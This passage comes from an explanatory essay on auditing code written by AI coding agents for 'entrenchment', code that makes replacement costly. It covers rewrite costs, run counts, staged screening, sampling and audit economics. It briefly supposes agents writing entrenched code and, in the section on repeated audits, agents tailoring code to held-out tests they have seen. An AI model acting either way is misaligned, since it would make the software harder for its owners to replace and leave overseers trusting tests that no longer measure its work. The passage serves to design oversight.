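The cost of running the rewriter doesn't include the human work of preparing the trial and interpreting its results. For one module, an auditor might spend four hours on the specification, two on held-out tests, one on the test copy and three on working out why tests failed. At a hypothetical rate of $100 an hour, those ten hours cost $1,000, about the same as 333 rewrite attempts at $3 each.

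An agent can draft the specification, but a thorough one for deeply connected code still takes a lot of work. *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* describes a change to a TypeScript application with 717,725 lines of code. The application had required a panel to stay open while an AI request was running. Its developer wanted requests to continue after the user closed the panel, and the panel to pick up the same stream of text when it was reopened.

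The developer wrote a 20-line request, which the agent turned into a 55-page specification. The agent checked the specification against the existing code 14 times, changed the code, and then checked the new code against the specification 17 times. It stopped after two checks in a row found nothing, having corrected 201 mistakes. The job touched 189 files, took three days and cost $2,430, or about $13 a file.

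This was one refactoring, not an audit, and the developer had also built the agent. Nobody reviewed the code, and no existing tests covered the new behaviour. The developer ran the program over about thirty later sessions and saw no bugs. When the developer was asked how to tell whether the agent had settled an ambiguous point correctly, the reply was "I don't." An auditor needs to be able to tell, because an error in the specification may later look like entrenchment. Someone who knows the business has to check the important lines, and their time is an additional cost beyond the $2,430.

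A month of the shop's recorded requests contains customers' names and purchases, so somebody has to remove the personal details. They have to keep the currencies, amounts and times, because the trouble with morning invoices appears only when a sale and a rate correction happen in a particular order. The company also has to decide which outside services may receive the data. By default, Anthropic keeps data from its Fable models for 30 days for safety monitoring, though eligible customers can arrange for it to keep none. Anthropic charges 10% more to keep processing within the United States.

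A company can build the test copy and clean the data once for the whole system, so the second module is cheaper to audit than the first. Each module still needs its own specification and tests.

### How many runs are enough

An agent's score can vary widely between attempts at the same task. When Sas and colleagues repeated a rebuild three times with the same library and documents, the standard deviation in the share of held-out tests passed averaged 12 percentage points. With only one attempt on each version of `rates`, the two scores could therefore differ by 15 points by chance.

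If an auditor runs each version *n* times and compares the averages, the standard error of the difference is

√(2 × 12² / *n*)

The factor of 2 is there because both averages are uncertain. For a standard error of 5 points, *n* has to be 2 × 144 / 25 = 11.5, which rounds up to 12 runs of each version.

| Runs of each version | Standard error (points) | 95% margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|
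| 1 | 17.0 | ±33 |
| 3 | 9.8 | ±19 |
| 12 | 4.9 | ±10 |
| 23 | 3.5 | ±7 |
| 48 | 2.4 | ±5 |

Even with 12 runs of each version, an auditor who required the margin of error to exclude zero would detect a true difference of 10 points only about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes 23 runs of each. Twelve runs of each version cost $72 in total at $3 a run, or $576 at $24 a run.

The 12 points come from one inexpensive model rebuilding whole libraries, and they refer to pass rates, not hours of work. Results could vary more or less with another model or a smaller module. A pilot with a few runs of each version would give the auditor a better figure for the formula.

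Individual tests can settle a question sooner than the overall pass rate. Suppose the test that prints a morning invoice fails in all five rewrites of the agent's `rates` and in none of the five rewrites of the baseline. If the version made no difference, five failures spread at random over ten runs would all land on the agent's version once in 252 times. The auditor should choose that test beforehand, because searching through 40 tests for a striking pattern raises the chance of finding one by luck.

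Repetition can't correct blind spots that every run shares, so the 12 runs should be divided among models from several developers.

If the company wants an average for all of an agent's work rather than a verdict on one module, a fixed budget is usually better spent on a few runs on many modules than on many runs on a few, because results vary between modules as well as between runs. Patel and colleagues kept costs down by running each version once, and much of the random variation averages out over their hundreds of tasks.

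### A staged audit of 1,000 modules

Suppose a company has 1,000 modules written by agents, and 20 of them are entrenched. The company first screens all 1,000 with metrics and impact analysis, then does trial rewrites of only the flagged modules. These numbers are invented.

The screen catches 80% of the entrenched modules and wrongly flags 10% of the others. The trial rewrites confirm 90% of the entrenched modules that reach them and wrongly confirm 5% of the rest.

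| | Entrenched | Not entrenched | Total | Share entrenched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All modules | 20 | 980 | 1,000 | 2% |
| Flagged by the screen | 16 | 98 | 114 | 14% |
| Confirmed by trial rewrites | 14.4 | 4.9 | 19.3 | 75% |

A screen that correctly clears 90% of the ordinary modules still flags 114 modules, and six out of seven of those are false alarms, because there are 49 ordinary modules for every entrenched one. An owner who acted on the whole list would mostly be rewriting sound code. The trial rewrites reduce the list to about 19 modules, 14 of which are entrenched. The audit misses nearly six entrenched modules, four at the screen and between one and two at the rewrites.

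Putting all 1,000 modules through trial rewrites would find 18 of the 20 but also wrongly confirm 49 ordinary modules, so only 27% of the findings would be right. The screen makes the final list more accurate as well as reducing the work.

| | Staged audit | Trial rewrites of everything |
|---|---|---|
| Modules put through trial rewrites | 114 | 1,000 |
| Attempts, at 24 per module | 2,736 | 24,000 |
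| Model costs, at $3 per attempt | $8,200 | $72,000 |
| Staff costs, at $1,000 per module | $114,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Entrenched modules found | 14.4 | 18 |
| False findings | 4.9 | 49 |

Testing everything finds 3.6 more entrenched modules but costs about $950,000 more, or over $260,000 for each additional module. That might be worth it for software that controls a power station, but hardly for an online shop.

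If three attempts on each version of a flagged module give clearly similar results, the auditor can easily reduce staff costs by stopping there instead of completing all 24 and spending hours on the details. The auditor has to set this stopping rule in advance, or they may be tempted to keep running a module until it fails.

The example also assumes that the two stages make independent mistakes, which is optimistic. The screen will tend to flag central modules with many users, and these may also be the hardest to judge in a trial rewrite. If the rewrites wrongly confirmed 15% of the false flags instead of 5%, about half of the final findings would be right.

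### When entrenchment is rarer

Nobody knows how common entrenchment is, and the number of entrenched modules affects the result more than any other figure in the example. The next table changes only that number.

| Entrenched, per 1,000 | Flagged | Share of flags that are right | Findings | Share of findings that are right | Trials per entrenched module found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 170 | 47% | 76.5 | 94% | 2 |
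| 20 | 114 | 14% | 19.3 | 75% | 8 |
| 5 | 104 | 4% | 8.6 | 42% | 29 |
| 2 | 101 | 2% | 6.4 | 22% | 70 |

The company does almost as much work when there are two entrenched modules as when there are 20, because most of the flags are false in both cases. But with only two, more than three quarters of the final findings are wrong.

If 20 of 1,000 modules are entrenched, the odds that any given module is entrenched are 1 to 49 before the audit. A flag multiplies those odds by 0.80/0.10 = 8, and a confirmation multiplies them by 0.90/0.05 = 18. After both, the odds are 8 × 18 = 144 to 49, a probability of 75%. If only two modules are entrenched, the final odds are 144 to 499, or 22%. Findings are more likely to be wrong than right when fewer than about 7 modules in 1,000 are entrenched.

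A person can then review the short list of 6 to 19 modules, which is affordable. If the reviewer reads the code and its history, keeps 95% of the true findings and rejects 80% of the false ones, the share of findings that are true rises from 75% to 93% in the main example, and from 22% to 58% in the rarest case. Running the same rewriters again would help much less.

One confirmed module is therefore not enough evidence for a company to accuse an agent of writing entrenched code. The company should first check what the module does and whether a simple repair is available, because both are useful to know even if the finding turns out to be false.

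### Random samples of unflagged modules

In the main example, the screen passes 886 modules, and four of them are entrenched. The company doesn't know about those four, but it can estimate how many entrenched modules the screen missed by also running trial rewrites on a random sample of the 886.

A random sample is best at catching common problems. Suppose an agent has made 10% of the unflagged modules read other modules' data straight from disk, which doesn't show up in a dependency graph. A random sample of 50 unflagged modules has about a 0.5% chance (0.9⁵⁰) of missing all of them. The agent can't avoid this check by improving its metrics, because the choice of modules doesn't depend on them.

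The same sample is poor at finding rare cases. With only four entrenched modules among the 886, a sample of 50 has a 79% chance of containing none of them. If the sample contains none, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of unflagged modules that are entrenched is still almost 6%, or about 51 modules. Lowering that limit to 1% takes a sample of about 300 with no entrenched modules, nearly three times as many trials as the staged audit.

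Errors in the rewrites make the sample harder to interpret. At a false-confirmation rate of 5%, a sample of 50 ordinary modules would produce two or three false findings. An auditor can correct for this:

estimated share entrenched = (share confirmed − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05)

If the trials confirm four of the 50, the estimate is 3.5%, or 31 of the 886. If they confirm two, the estimate falls below zero, so the findings could all be false. An estimate that can change from none to 31 because of two modules is too unstable to rely on, so a person needs to check every confirmed module in the sample.

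The company may want to sample important modules more heavily. It could check half of the payment modules and one in 20 of the others. To estimate the total, it would then count each case found in the payment modules as two and each case found elsewhere as 20. Adding up the cases without these weights would overstate the share that comes from payment modules.

### Whether the audit pays for itself

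The audit might not be worth the shop's time. Replacing the agent's `rates` takes 14 hours longer than replacing the baseline. Before any trial rewrite, the owner would know only that the screen had flagged `rates`, which in the example means a 14% chance of entrenchment. If there is also a 50% chance that the shop will ever want to replace `rates`, the expected loss is 0.14 × 0.5 × 14, or about one hour, which is much less than the ten hours of audit work needed to avoid it.

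For a payment system where entrenchment could add 2,000 hours to a replacement, the same probabilities give an expected loss of 140 hours. Security problems might also force the company to replace the system quickly. An audit can also be worthwhile when one agent wrote hundreds of modules, because a habit found in a few of them probably affects others. Auditors should therefore start with modules that the company is likely to replace and where entrenchment would add many hours, even if other modules have worse coupling scores.

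Entrenchment may also cost money while a module stays in use. The most detailed evidence comes from Sturtevant's *System Design and the Cost of Architectural Complexity* (2013), a study of eight releases of one commercial product. Sturtevant classified files with many indirect dependencies in both directions as "core" and those with few in either direction as "peripheral".

Programmers fixed 3.4 times as many bugs in a typical core file as in a peripheral file of the same size, age and internal complexity. In a core file whose functions were also complex, they fixed eight times as many as in a simple peripheral file, or about one every two releases instead of one every 17.

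Sturtevant then followed 178 developers and compared each person's output in different releases, which avoids confusing the difficulty of the core with the skill of the people assigned to it. After adjustment for experience, type of work and other factors, a developer working entirely in core files would write an estimated 46% fewer lines of code for new features than the same developer working entirely outside them. The effect on bug fixing was stronger. Staff turnover also varied as much as tenfold depending on how much work people did in complex code.

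Lines of code are a rough measure of productivity, because a careful change to the core may be short but valuable. Core files may also do harder jobs. These findings cover the cost of maintaining code by hand at one company before coding agents existed, not the cost of replacing it.

In *Understanding Architectural Complexity, Maintenance Burden, and Developer Sentiment*, Cai, He and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in 1,252 Google projects. In projects with higher propagation cost, developers devoted a larger share of their lines of code to fixing bugs and a smaller share to new features. In 7,200 survey responses, developers who spent more of their effort on features felt less hindered by complexity. Only about 45% of changes had a label marking them as a feature or a bug fix, so the comparison left out much of the work. Cai and colleagues do not treat the correlation as proof of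 a cause. An older product may have both more tangled code and more users reporting bugs.

Sturtevant suggests that companies convert such effects into money to decide whether a redesign is worthwhile, and an auditor can set an upper limit on the benefit in the same way. Suppose ten developers cost $1.5 million a year, spend a fifth of their time in entrenched modules and work there at half speed. The slowdown then costs $150,000 a year. The staged audit above costs about $122,000, excluding repairs, so it could pay for itself within a year or two, but only if most of the slowdown is avoidable. Some of it won't be, because some functions are difficult to work on even when they are well written.

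### Auditing again as dependence grows

A module that passes an audit in its first week may fail one a year later, after other code has come to rely on its accidental behaviour. The checks that take little effort can run at every release. A trial rewrite makes sense when these checks find an important change, such as several new callers or a new file that another program has started to read. For the most important modules, the company might also schedule a trial rewrite for a fixed date, in case dependence grows where the checks can't detect it.

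Later audits should take less work, because the specification, baseline and test copy need only updating. The held-out tests have to stay hidden between audits from the agents that maintain the module, or those agents may write code to suit the tests. Each audit also needs some new tests for uses of the module that didn't exist at the last one.

Repeating an audit makes a false finding more likely. If an ordinary module has a 5% chance of a false confirmation in each round and the rounds are independent, it has a 19% chance of at least one in four rounds a year. The auditor should therefore compare each result with earlier ones instead of acting on the first failure.

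An excess that rises over time is more informative than a single high one, as long as the baseline has been through the same later changes in its own copy of the system. If the excess for `rates` rose from 14 hours in January to 22 in June and 40 in December, the owner would have reason to remove the lookup of earlier sales soon, even with no plans to replace the module.
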